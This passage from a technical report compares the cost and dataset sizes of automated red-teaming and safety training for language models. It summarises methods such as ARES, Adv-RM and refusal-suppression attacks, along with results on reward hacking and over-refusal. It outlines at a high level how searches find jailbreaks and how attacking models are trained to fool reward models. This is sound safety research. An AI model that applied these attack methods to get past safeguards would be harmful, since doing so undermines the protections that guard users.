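Assuming an A100 rents for $2 an hour, the search cost at most $144, or 3.6 cents per failure, and the full 13 hours cost $208. Each attempt cost about 2.3 cents, roughly twice the 1.2 cents assumed earlier for generating and judging one. The exact rental price hardly matters for a comparison with human attackers, because an A100 would have to rent for about $244 an hour before a failure from this search cost as much as the $4.40 in crowdworker pay per success.

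Some of that gap comes from differences between the two projects. The automated search attacked a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with single prompts and succeeded nearly twice as often as the crowdworkers, who held conversations with models of up to 52 billion parameters. But the gap would remain large against a safer target. If 4.3% of attempts succeeded and each took the same time, finding a failure would cost about 53 cents in computing.

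At such a low rate, the search would take the 133 hours calculated earlier and training would still take only four, so the search would account for 97% of the total time. A larger policy could increase training's share. Training becomes much slower as the policy grows, because it has to update the policy's weights and generate four answers to each prompt. The search needs only one answer from the policy per attempt, and the 8-billion-parameter model that writes the attacks doesn't necessarily have to grow with the policy.

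### Four methods compared

Liang and colleagues also timed their own system, ARES, against three earlier automated methods (FLIRT, APRT and FERRET) in producing 3,000 successful prompts. The last column assumes each method kept all eight processors busy.

| Method | Hours | Seconds per prompt | Processor-hours per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | 6.75 | 8.1 | 0.018 |
| FERRET | 8.5 | 10.2 | 0.023 |
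| FLIRT | 12 | 14.4 | 0.032 |
| APRT | 28 | 33.6 | 0.075 |

APRT, the slowest method, took about four times as long as the fastest, though its time is an estimate. It probably took longest because it retrains its attacking model on successful attacks over several rounds, while the other three methods only run existing models. For example, FLIRT adds successful prompts to the attacking model's list of examples, and FERRET repeatedly alters prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

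The comparison isn't entirely even, because Liang and colleagues built their own versions of the three rival methods, and a team usually knows best how to make its own system run fast. They also selected the 3,000 prompts differently for each method: the first 3,000 unique successes for FLIRT, the highest-scoring prompts from a finished collection for FERRET, and only prompts from the fully trained attacker for APRT. APRT's hours therefore include training an attacker that could presumably write more prompts in less time. A developer who needed 30,000 prompts instead of 3,000 might find the gap between the methods smaller.

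At $2 per processor-hour, the four methods would cost between $108 and $448 for 3,000 prompts. This $340 difference is small for almost any developer, so the choice should usually depend on the quality and variety of the prompts. The difference in speed matters more when the policy rarely fails. In the second round, the discovery rate fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. If each method slowed down by the same factor, the fastest would need about four days and the slowest about 17.

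### The search for attacks on GPT-5.6

A company that deploys a frontier model may spend far more on automated search. OpenAI reports that it used over 700,000 A100-equivalent hours to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A universal jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's defences on many harmful requests. The unit converts work on other processors into the time an A100 would need, so the actual running time was probably shorter.

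This is nearly 10,000 times the computation that Liang and colleagues used for their search. It would take 80 years on one A100, or about 29 days on a thousand. At $2 per A100-hour, it would cost $1.4 million, more than twice the lower limit on the cost of Anthropic's whole 2022 campaign.

The two searches had very different targets, however. At the pace of Liang and colleagues, 700,000 processor-hours would yield about 39 million failures. OpenAI was looking for universal jailbreaks, which are much rarer, in a much larger model with additional safeguards. One universal jailbreak can expose thousands of unsafe responses, so the cost per jailbreak is not comparable to the cost per response.

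OpenAI used the jailbreaks to strengthen GPT-5.6's system-level defences, which include classifiers that detect abuse separately from the model's own refusals (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The 700,000 hours therefore indicate how much effort a wealthy developer will put into finding attacks that could cause severe harm, not how much is needed to build a training set for a reward model.

The same document shows how quickly known attacks can become less productive. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%, so the average number of attempts needed to get one response that isn't a refusal rose from about 2.4 to about 11.8. New attacks might work more often, because OpenAI could train Astra with the older ones in mind.

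Old attacks are still useful because rerunning them takes only the computing for each prompt and answer. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it checked whether jailbreaks from earlier testing still worked and also ran new automated searches with its latest attacking models. Old attacks can reveal a known weakness that has returned, but finding weaknesses that nobody has seen requires new searches, which cost more as these weaknesses become rarer.

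### Costs outside the totals

The 13 hours that Liang and colleagues report don't include designing the search. Its attacks draw on 6 categories of topic, 8 of goal, 10 of persona and 12 of tactic, each with a list of specific examples. If one person spent two weeks on the design at $50 an hour (both assumed), the labour would cost $4,000, about 28 times the assumed $144 for the search. A team can reuse such lists on later models, but has to extend them to find new kinds of failure.

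The researchers also tried several settings for how strongly the search should favour attacks that had worked. Low values made it slow to focus on those attacks, while high values risked making it repeat a narrow set. The reported time covers only one run with the setting they chose, so a team that starts from nothing will also spend time on unsuccessful runs.

The cost figure also leaves out human checking. At an assumed $1 per label, the 300 labels from the three researchers who tested the judge model would cost $300, twice as much as the computing for the search. Having one person check all 4,000 failures would cost $4,000.

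Carefully checking crowdworkers' attacks can cost more than collecting them. Ganguli and colleagues had only about 3% of their dataset reviewed, with three people checking each conversation for $20 an hour or more. At $20 an hour, a three-minute review would cost $1, and three reviews of every attack would cost about $117,000. The total cost of the crowdworkers may have been little more than half of that.

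The work also exposes people to disturbing text. Ganguli and colleagues interviewed professionals who had managed this kind of work at large technology companies, and took precautions on their advice. Attackers could choose topics within their own limits. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it, and could talk to each other and the researchers in a chat channel. The researchers paid reviewers for their time instead of setting quotas, because quotas can add to the stress.

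In a survey, the reviewers gave average ratings of 0.31 for how upset they felt and 0.24 for how afraid, on a scale from 0 to 4. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because it comes from 49 voluntary responses by 15 people, and anyone who found the work too upsetting could have stopped before answering. An automated search spares people from writing attacks and seeing most of the answers, but somebody still has to read the answers that need checking, which are disproportionately the harmful ones.

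Expert knowledge may be the largest missing cost. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers asked the model how to make weapons or illegal drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether those workers could tell a correct answer from a plausible but useless one. A judge model may have the same difficulty. If an expert charges $100 an hour and needs half an hour per answer, each check costs $50 instead of $1. Under the error rates assumed earlier, a developer would pay such experts about $51,000 to confirm 1,000 unsafe responses at a discovery rate of 63.5%, and about $96,000 at 4.3%.

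## Experiments that vary the red-team data given to a reward model

Researchers found that small reward models trained from scratch learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 pairs. Others started with a reward model or dataset that was already good and got large improvements by adding 1,000 to 4,000 examples of its errors. Both findings can be true because learning what a good answer looks like takes far more data than correcting a few specific mistakes.

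### Training from scratch

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, labelled their data with a 6-billion-parameter reward model to avoid the cost of human labels. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they marked as preferred the one that this "gold" model scored higher. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on different amounts of this data. They also used the gold model's scores to check whether a policy's answers were really improving or only scoring better with the small reward model.

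Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that threshold they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The larger models didn't need much less data to reach the threshold, but Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicts some of OpenAI's internal results and may be peculiar to their setup. Training a reward model four times on the same comparisons didn't raise the policy's gold score, while training it once on four times as many comparisons raised the score substantially. A developer with too few red-team examples therefore probably can't make up for the shortage by training on them for longer.

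More data also reduced reward hacking. One way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score then follows

d · (α − β·d),

where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the policy's usual output (it is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions). The number α is the rate at which true quality rises at first, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors catch up. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the peak is 2.5 at d = 5. If better data halved β, the peak would be 5 at d = 10. Gao and colleagues could predict α and β well from the size of the reward model, but they found no such clean rule for the amount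 of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, looked for that rule with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label the comparisons, and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters on them. For each trained model, they ran best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest true gain. This peak gain rose roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

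This growth is slow, with 41% of the predicted improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons coming by 6,000 and 77% by 60,000. For the smallest reward model, growth in line with log M fitted almost as well, so the exact curve is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues added noise to the labels, so that about a third differed from the gold model's preference.

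The smooth curve shows no sign of a threshold at 2,000, though probably only two or three of the ten dataset sizes it is based on were that small. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the number of prompts also grew with the size of the dataset, from 2 to 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the wider range of prompts, and 600 failures from 600 different attacks might well improve a reward model more than 600 failures from two attacks.

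An idealized calculation explains the slow growth. Suppose the true quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and perhaps only a share p of those are relevant to a new prompt. At best, the reward model identifies the best of the relevant answers, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain over the starting policy is at most

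σ · √(2 · ln(1 + 2pM)).

If p is 1%, the limit is about 2.5σ for 1,000 comparisons, 3.3σ for 10,000 and 3.9σ for 100,000. The limit depends only on the product of p and M, so 1,000 comparisons with p at 10% have the same limit as 10,000 with p at 1%. Like the earlier analysis of coverage, this favours relevant data. However, the proof assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing how good the answers are. Red teamers choose pairs because they expose an error, so the limit may not apply to them.

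Both experiments measured general answer quality, and safety could need more or less data. It could need less because telling a refusal from bomb-making instructions is easier than ranking two decent essays, or more because people deliberately search for unsafe responses that the reward model will misjudge.

### Contrastive pairs in a safety reward model

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, trained a safety reward model to score answers during automated multi-turn attacks. They started from Meta's language model Llama-2-7B and trained it on 113,593 pairs from three combined data sources.

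| Source | Pairs |
|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset | 51,166 |
| Anthropic's public harmlessness comparisons | 42,393 |
| Answers from open models, rated by GPT-3.5 | 20,034 |

Zhang and colleagues used only the contrastive pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, which have one safe and one unsafe answer. These made up about a sixth of the dataset's more than 300,000 pairs. In early tests, adding pairs of two safe or two unsafe answers made the reward model less accurate. The researchers read some of these pairs and found that the two answers often differed little in safety, which probably added noise. When GPT-3.5 rated the answers, the researchers similarly kept a pair only if its ratings were at least three points apart on a five-point scale.

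A developer can therefore add a great many safety pairs and end up with a worse reward model. Zhang and colleagues give no figures for the drop and measured it on their own test set, so its size is unclear. The result may also depend on what the reward model is for. One that only has to separate safe answers from unsafe ones doesn't need pairs of two unsafe answers, but one that should prefer a mildly harmful answer to a very harmful one may need them.

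On a test set of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, Zhang and colleagues' finished reward model agreed with the human label 72.5% of the time. Meta's safety reward model scored 74.7% after training on about a million pairs, nearly nine times as many. The 2.2-point difference is consistent with the slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found, but the comparison is weak because the two models were trained on different data, and more than a third of Zhang and colleagues' pairs came from the same collection as the test. The test also doesn't separate reward models well, since even Meta's helpfulness reward model scored 71.0%. Noisy labels may be part of the reason, as Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with its crowdworkers.

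Zhang and colleagues added the 20,034 GPT-3.5 pairs because reward models tend to do better on answers like those they were trained on. They don't report the accuracy without these pairs, so it is hard to say how much the pairs contributed. They used the reward model to guide and score attacks, rather than to train a policy, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model would resist reward hacking.

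### Repairing a reward model with ARES

Liang and colleagues started with two models trained by other developers, using Qwen3-1.7B as the policy and a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model as the reward model. The Skywork model did very well on public benchmarks. The researchers trained the policy for helpfulness on HelpSteer2, a public dataset, and then searched for failures.

A judge model rated each of the policy's answers from 0 (safe) to 5 (extremely harmful). The reward model scored the attacking model's harmful and safe answers. Liang and colleagues used the labels A, B and C for the three kinds of failure described earlier.

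| Type | What went wrong | What it repairs |
|---|---|---|
| A | The reward model overrated the attacker's harmful answer, but the policy behaved safely | Reward model |
| B | The policy gave a harmful answer, and the reward model scored it low | Policy |
| C | The policy gave a harmful answer, and the reward model overrated it | Both |

They repaired the reward model first because the policy learns from its scores. If they had repaired the policy first, the reward model would still have overrated type C answers and rewarded the policy for them. Both stages also included HelpSteer2 and FalseReject, a dataset meant to prevent over-refusal.

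The repair raised the reward model's safety accuracy on RewardBench from 93.2% to 97.6%. RewardBench is a benchmark that tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Error rates on the safety questions therefore fell by about two-thirds. (A simple average of the five safety subsets gives 93.5% before the repair, so the gain may be slightly smaller.)

Most of the gain came from a single subset, DoNotAnswer, where accuracy rose from 78.7% to 94.8%. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.4% on harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the repaired model wrongly preferred a refusal slightly more often. Its average scores for chat and reasoning changed by less than half a point.

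This is good evidence that a small amount of targeted data can improve a reward model that already works, but it doesn't show that the same data could train one from scratch. Before the repair, the Skywork model had already learned from other people's preference data and ranked about 14 out of 15 safety pairs correctly, so Liang and colleagues only had to correct its remaining errors.

Correcting errors takes so little data because, under the Bradley–Terry loss, a trained reward model learns mainly from the pairs it misranks, while an untrained one learns from every pair. If the Skywork model misranked generic pairs at the same 6.8% rate as on RewardBench, a set of 10,800 pairs would contain only about 730 errors. A search for failures can collect as many errors in far fewer pairs.

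A developer who reports that 4,000 examples were enough is therefore counting only the last addition to a much larger dataset. This may not matter if a good reward model is already freely available. But a developer working in a language or field where public reward models perform poorly might first need tens of thousands of ordinary pairs. Fixing an existing reward model also takes some ordinary data, because training only on failures can make the model worse at what it already does well.

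### How well the size comparison holds up

Liang and colleagues compared their targeted data with 10,800 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, using the same two-stage repair for both. The table shows how often their judge model rated the policy's answers completely safe on two sets of harmful prompts, HarmBench and StrongReject.

| Safety data | HarmBench | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness training only) | 75% | 79% |
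| 10,800 public pairs | 88% | 94% |
| 2,000 targeted samples | 91% | – |
| 4,000 targeted samples | 95% | 97% |
| Targeted samples without adaptive search | 88% | 91% |
| 3,000 targeted prompts, reward model not repaired | 86% | 94% |

On HarmBench, 2,000 targeted samples did three points better than 10,800 public pairs. Zhang and colleagues count 510 prompts in HarmBench. If Liang and colleagues used them all, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The safer conclusion is that the 2,000 samples matched the public pairs. The seven-point lead with 4,000 samples is about four standard errors and harder to attribute to chance, though another training run might still give a somewhat different result.

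The benefit of adding samples also shrank. The first 2,000 cut the share of unsafe answers from 25% to 9%, and the next 2,000 cut it to 5%.

When Liang and colleagues replaced the adaptive search with uniformly random choices of topics, personas, goals and tactics, the safe share fell to 88% on HarmBench, the same as with the public pairs, and on StrongReject it was lower than with the public pairs. This suggests most of the advantage came from concentrating on the attacks that worked, since the same attacking model wrote the prompts in both cases. It also eases the earlier worry that an adaptive search would find too narrow a range of failures, at least for these two benchmarks. But Liang and colleagues don't say whether the uniform search produced as many failures. If it produced fewer, some of the gap may come from the amount of data.

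Repairing the reward model explains only part of the improvement in the policy. Liang and colleagues separately trained the policy on 3,000 of their prompts with the original reward model, and the share of safe responses reached 86% on HarmBench and 94% on StrongReject. If this policy started from the same point as the others, training on better prompts accounted for 11 of the 20 points gained on HarmBench and 15 of the 18 on StrongReject. The rest came from the repaired reward model and the 1,000 additional samples together.

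The same test also compared ARES with the earlier red-teaming methods, each supplying 3,000 successful prompts. The share of safe responses on HarmBench was 81% with FLIRT, 82% with FERRET and 83% with APRT, and all three led to more wrong refusals than ARES. So the choice of search method changed the safe share by three to five points, with the same number of prompts and no change to the reward model.

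The public pairs may also have been a weak baseline. Liang and colleagues call the 10,800 pairs the full PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, while Zhang and colleagues describe a dataset of the same name with over 300,000 pairs. The smaller set is probably a subset or another release. If it had the same mix as the larger one, only about 1,800 of its pairs would be contrastive, and the rest would be of the kind that made Zhang and colleagues' reward model worse. Every ARES pair contrasts a harmful answer with a safe one, so the experiment may partly compare a contrastive dataset with a mixed one. A fairer test would use 10,800 contrastive public pairs.

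The judge model may also have favoured ARES. It counts an answer as completely safe only if the policy refuses to engage with the request at all. A policy that learned from the public pairs to discuss a harmful topic cautiously, without giving useful instructions, would lose points. The ARES policy wrongly refused 10% of harmless requests, compared with 9% for the policy trained with public pairs, so its advantage did not come simply from refusing everything.

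The experiment also doesn't show whether the unsafe responses have to come from the policy itself. In type A failures, the attacking model wrote the harmful answer, and Liang and colleagues don't report how many failures were of each type or test the types separately. It is also unclear how many of the 4,000 samples were used to train the reward model, since type B failures were used only for the policy. If, hypothetically, the three types were equally common, the reward model would have learned from about 2,700 targeted pairs.

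Liang and colleagues repeated the procedure with a different attacking model and got almost the same results, with 96% of responses safe on HarmBench. They didn't repeat it with a different policy or reward model. A larger policy might fail less often and in subtler ways, so it could need quite a different number of examples from the 1.7-billion-parameter model they used.

### Attacking the reward model directly

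A developer can also search for answers that fool the reward model, even if the policy doesn't yet produce them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) did this at Nvidia with a method called Adv-RM, described in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. It finds low-quality answers in general, such as ones with gibberish in the middle, rather than specifically harmful ones.

Adv-RM uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against two reward models. The attacking model earns a high reward when the target reward model scores its answer above the ordinary policy's average for that prompt but the second reward model scores it very low. Such a disagreement suggests that the answer is unlike the target's training data. Bukharin and colleagues keep only answers with an unusually large disagreement and pair each with a better-than-average answer from the ordinary policy. They need no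 human labels because they assume the adversarial answer is the worse of the two.

The assumption usually held. In a test with 128 prompts, a gold reward model judged the adversarial answer worse in over 99% of cases. When the researchers attacked three leading public reward models, human judges confirmed between 79% and 100% of the errors. At the lower end, about a fifth of the pairs would have the wrong label or no clear winner.

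Each reward model had its own weakness. One from Skywork gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, while the largest, with 340 billion parameters, rewarded answers without punctuation. Attacks on one reward model rarely worked on another. This is a reason for developers to find examples with their own reward model, since a public collection of another model's errors might contain few relevant ones.

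Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 adversarial pairs to their ordinary preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack stopped working. In RLHF with the new reward model, the policy could train for about three times as many steps before reward hacking set in. When they used human preference data instead of labels from a gold model, the policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps. The best answers got only slightly better. The main benefit was that quality didn't collapse when training went on too long.

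Results were best with around 1,000 adversarial pairs and got worse with more, probably because the attacking model kept producing similar answers and the reward model overfitted to them. Liang and colleagues still saw gains between 2,000 and 4,000 samples, perhaps because their search combined many topics and tactics. The useful number of examples seems to depend a good deal on how varied they are.

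Bukharin and colleagues also compared their adversarial pairs with a method that adds comparisons using random answers to other prompts. That method expanded the dataset to two to five times its original size and worked quite well, but RLHF was still much more stable with the adversarial pairs. This result supports using targeted data, and it doesn't depend on ARES or PKU-SafeRLHF.

The Adv-RM results are much weaker evidence about safety. The reward model's safety accuracy on RewardBench was 85.4% with ordinary training and 85.1% with Adv-RM, so learning to recognize gibberish and missing punctuation did not improve its judgement of harmful answers. A developer could perhaps adapt the method by replacing the second reward model with a safety judge, so that the attacking model is rewarded for harmful answers that the target scores highly. The method would then miss any harmful answer that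 the judge rated safe, just as Adv-RM misses bad answers that both reward models score highly.

Most of the additional computing time in Adv-RM goes to training the attacking model. Ordinary RLHF took 224 A100 hours in this project, and two rounds of Adv-RM raised the total to 672. Of the 448 additional hours, 384 went to training the attacking models and 64 to retraining the reward model. At the $2 per hour assumed earlier, the additional hours would cost about $900. If each round supplied 1,000 pairs, finding one pair took about 0.19 processor-hours, roughly ten times the processor time needed to find a failure with ARES, which runs its attacking model without training it.

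## Experiments that vary the amount of safety data given to the model itself

A few hundred safety examples can make a language model much less likely to comply with plainly harmful requests. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 20,000 general instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 safety demonstrations. Each demonstration pairs a harmful request with a safe answer, usually a refusal, for the model to imitate. This method needs no reward model or unsafe responses.

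The harmful requests came from Anthropic's crowdworker campaign. Bianchi and colleagues picked 2,000 of them at random, then had GPT-3.5 rewrite them as instructions and write safe answers. The crowdworkers had aimed their requests at Anthropic's models, not LLaMA, and the new training set left out those models' harmful answers.

When Bianchi and colleagues tested a model trained without safety data on malicious instructions, 44 of the first 50 answers they read were unsafe. Adding only 100 safety demonstrations lowered harm scores, and safety improved substantially once the demonstrations made up about 3% of the training mix. They conclude that 500 to 1,000 demonstrations are enough. Results were similar for two other models, LLaMA-13B and Falcon-7B, and scores on general benchmarks hardly changed.

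The main drawback was over-refusal. With 2,000 demonstrations, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as where to shoot a photo.

The test was fairly easy because it used only direct requests, with no jailbreaks. The model's safety improvement also depended on how requests were phrased. When trained on questions ("How do I break into a house?") instead of instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"), the model complied with harmful instructions more often.

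### Recent size curves

Three newer experiments varied the amount of safety data for more recent models. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates and used larger models to write safe answers, including the reasoning. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used demonstrations to train a Llama model that could follow instructions but had no safety training. *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used preference pairs to train models that accept images as well as text.

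| Model | Training data | Examples | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Safe answers with reasoning | 100 to 2,000 | 50 harmful questions, asked plainly and with two kinds of attack | Far fewer successful attacks with 1,000 than with 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Safe answers to harmful requests | 600; 1,000; 1,800 | 2,000 new prompts from the same collection | 2.75%; 1.00%; 0.70% unsafe |
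| Qwen2-VL-7B | Preference pairs with images | 1,000; 20,000; 53,101 | Eight safety benchmarks | 87.90%; 95.85%; 96.89% safe |

The Llama curve seems to level off at about 1,000 examples. The number of unsafe answers fell from 55 to 20 and then to 14, and a difference of six out of 2,000 could easily be chance. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the curve may be flatter than it would be for unfamiliar attacks.

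Zhang and colleagues consider about 1,000 examples sufficient for the reasoning model. With that many examples of their "improved" reasoning, the average attack success rate across the three kinds of test fell from 63.3% to 6.7%. Another team had trained the same starting model on 15,000 examples, and attacks on that version succeeded 3.3% of the time. Each average covers 150 attempts, so the two versions differ by only about five successful attacks. The version trained on 15,000 examples wrongly refused 36.0% of harmless requests, compared with 6.7% for the version trained on 1,000.

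At the first point on the image model's curve, most of the safety gain comes from training the model to imitate 20,000 answers from the same dataset before the preference training. That step raised its safety score from 71.49% to 87.14%. The first 1,000 preference pairs added less than one percentage point, and the other 52,000 added nine. Over-refusal rose from 4.06% with 1,000 pairs to 8.86% with 20,000, then fell to 6.26% with the full set.

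Li and colleagues also trained two models on random samples of 2,400 examples from three large safety datasets and on the full datasets with the same settings. The table shows the average share of unsafe answers on four benchmarks.

| Dataset and full size | Llama, 2,400 | Llama, full | Qwen3.5-9B, 2,400 | Qwen3.5-9B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge, 19,000 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 5.1% | 2.8% |
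| TRIDENT-Core, 26,000 | 3.1% | 2.5% | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| WildJailbreak, 262,000 | 17.7% | 10.8% | 10.2% | 10.1% |

In four of the six comparisons, the full dataset improved safety by at most about half a percentage point, even though it was 8 to 109 times as large. The choice of dataset mattered more. On both models, 2,400 examples from TRIDENT-Edge left fewer unsafe answers than all 262,000 from WildJailbreak, but they also caused more over-refusal. Llama wrongly refused 52% of harmless requests after training on the TRIDENT-Edge examples, compared with 29% after training on the full WildJailbreak set, which includes harmless requests that look dangerous.

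Small datasets also take much less compute to train on. Li and colleagues trained on 2,400 examples in about one GPU-hour. They estimate that training on WildJailbreak with its developers' original recipe, which also mixes in a general dataset, takes 289 GPU-hours.

### Filtered pairs against a larger set

The most detailed curve of results by dataset size comes from *When Do Model Internals Help?* by Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) at Peking University. They used DPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, the public safety dataset that also supplied the baseline for ARES. They compared random samples of the original data with a filtered subset in which every pair has one safe and one unsafe answer.

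The test used about 313 harmful requests with a refusal-suppression attack, in which the prompt includes instructions to avoid the usual wording of a refusal. Before DPO, the attack succeeded 34.9% of the time. The table shows its success rate after training.

| Pairs | Original data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 200 | 34.7% | 33.5% |
| 500 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
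| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 (filtered: 5,406) | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 19.8% | – |
| 20,000 | 16.3% | – |
| 40,000 | 12.2% | – |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | – |

Some 2,000 filtered pairs worked about as well as 40,000 original ones. With all 5,406 filtered pairs, only one attack succeeded, compared with about 31 after training on the full dataset. The full dataset contains the filtered pairs, so adding the other 57,688 made the result worse. (The figures for 100 and 200 pairs are averages of three training runs, and the rest come from single runs.)

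The way DPO works may explain this. When a pair has one safe and one unsafe answer, training on it pushes the policy toward safety. If both answers are unsafe, training may make one harmful answer more likely and the other less likely. If both are safe, the policy learns about some other quality, such as style. Guan and colleagues didn't test these cases separately.

The table partly supports this explanation. The filtered pairs make up about 9% of the full dataset, so a random sample of 20,000 should contain about 1,700 of them. Interpolating between the rows for 1,000 and 2,000 filtered pairs gives a success rate of about 16% for 1,700, almost exactly the rate for the 20,000 original pairs. At that size, the other 18,300 pairs seem to have made no difference. In smaller samples, the pairs that the filter would remove seem to have helped a little, perhaps because they gave the model more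 training steps, and in larger samples they did harm.

Unfiltered pairs from this dataset also made the reward model of Zhang, Zhou and colleagues less accurate, so developers should probably filter the dataset before using it to train a policy or a reward model.

The 0.3% came with more over-refusal. After DPO on the 5,406 filtered pairs, the small Qwen model refused 69.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which only sound dangerous, up from 47.6% before. Part of the gain in safety therefore probably came from a stronger tendency to refuse anything that sounded dangerous.

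For Llama-3.1-8B, the filtered pairs worked better than the full dataset on both measures. They reduced the success rate of refusal suppression attacks from 29.7% to zero, and refusals of harmless requests from 10.8% to 8.8%. With the full dataset, the rates were 12.5% and 9.2%.

### Why the curves flatten at different sizes

These curves level off at anywhere from about 1,000 examples to 20,000 or more, and one was still falling at 63,094. Much of this variation probably comes from differences in how long the model trained, how safe it was at the start, how hard the test was and what the examples contained.

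Most of the experiments trained the model for a fixed number of passes through the data, so a larger dataset brought more training as well as more information. Guan and colleagues made two passes in batches of 256 pairs, which meant only about two weight updates with 100 pairs, compared with nearly 500 with the full dataset. The small effects in the first rows of their table may therefore be due to too few updates rather than too few pairs.

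Their test of another method supports the same conclusion. Flow-based steering leaves the policy's weights unchanged and trains a small separate network to shift the policy's internal activations toward those of safe answers. With the same 200 filtered pairs, it reduced attack success to 27.4%, compared with 33.5% for DPO. Training the flow network took ten passes through the data in small batches. The 200 pairs evidently contained useful information that DPO had not extracted with its training recipe, though DPO did better than flow-based steering with 1,000 pairs.

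A developer with few examples should therefore try more training steps before paying for more data. This won't always help, since Gao and colleagues found that extra passes over the same comparisons didn't improve their reward models.

Earlier safety training can also make a small dataset look very effective. Zhang and colleagues trained four reasoning models on 1,000 examples, each with an empty reasoning section and the same one-sentence refusal. Before this training, Qwen3-14B already refused nearly all plain harmful questions, but two kinds of jailbreak succeeded against it 84% and 92% of the time. The training reduced both rates to 2%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had complied with 60% of the plain questions, and the same examples didn't improve its average.

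The most likely reason is that Qwen3-14B already tended to refuse and only had to extend this to more requests. Its size, which is twice as large, may also have helped. The improvement came with a drop in its score on a programming benchmark, from 63.9% to 25.9%.

More safety data can make an already fairly safe model worse. Qwen3-VL-8B gave safe answers 92.0% of the time before Wu and colleagues trained it. That fell to 90.5% after they trained it to imitate the 20,000 answers that had helped Qwen2-VL-7B so much. Preference training on the full dataset then raised it to 96.4%, about four points above where it started, compared with a gain of 25 points for Qwen2-VL-7B.

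An easy test can make a small safety dataset look sufficient, because few failures are left for more data to remove. When Li and colleagues replaced 2,400 WildJailbreak examples with all 262,000, their Llama model's rate of unsafe answers barely changed on one benchmark's plain requests, from 5.9% to 5.7%, but fell from 33.1% to 14.9% on the same benchmark's jailbreak prompts.

Finally, the content of the examples can matter more than their number. Zhang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on sets of 1,000 safety examples that differed in the reasoning leading to a refusal. Attacks succeeded 38.0% of the time after training on safe answers from DeepSeek-R1 with its usual reasoning. The rate was 7.3% with short reasoning from GPT-4o and 4.0% with reasoning that went through a fixed list of eight harm categories.

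Choosing a varied set of requests also helps. Li and colleagues selected 1,200 examples from TRIDENT-Core with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into thousands of more interpretable features. They counted a feature as a safety feature if it was active more often on harmful requests than on ordinary ones, then repeatedly picked the prompt that added the most new safety features per word. With these examples, the average share of unsafe answers was 8.9%, compared with 13.1% for 1,200 random examples from the same dataset. Selecting prompts to cover as few safety features as possible gave 13.2%.

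Without the correction for length, the method favoured long prompts, which tend to be jailbreaks. The resulting model did somewhat better on one set of jailbreaks but worse on simple harmful questions.

### Harmless examples and over-refusal

The mix of training data affects over-refusal at least as much as the total amount does. Li and colleagues trained the same Llama model on 2,400 examples in three mixes. Some of the examples were "borderline", meaning harmless requests that look dangerous, paired with answers that help with the harmless part.

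| Training mix | Unsafe answers | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 safety examples | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| 1,200 safety, 1,200 borderline | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| 2,400 borderline examples | 27.4% | 18.1% |

Replacing half of the safety examples halved the wrong refusals and added about two percentage points of unsafe answers. Most developers would probably accept that tradeoff. Replacing the other half reduced wrong refusals much less and made the model clearly unsafe.

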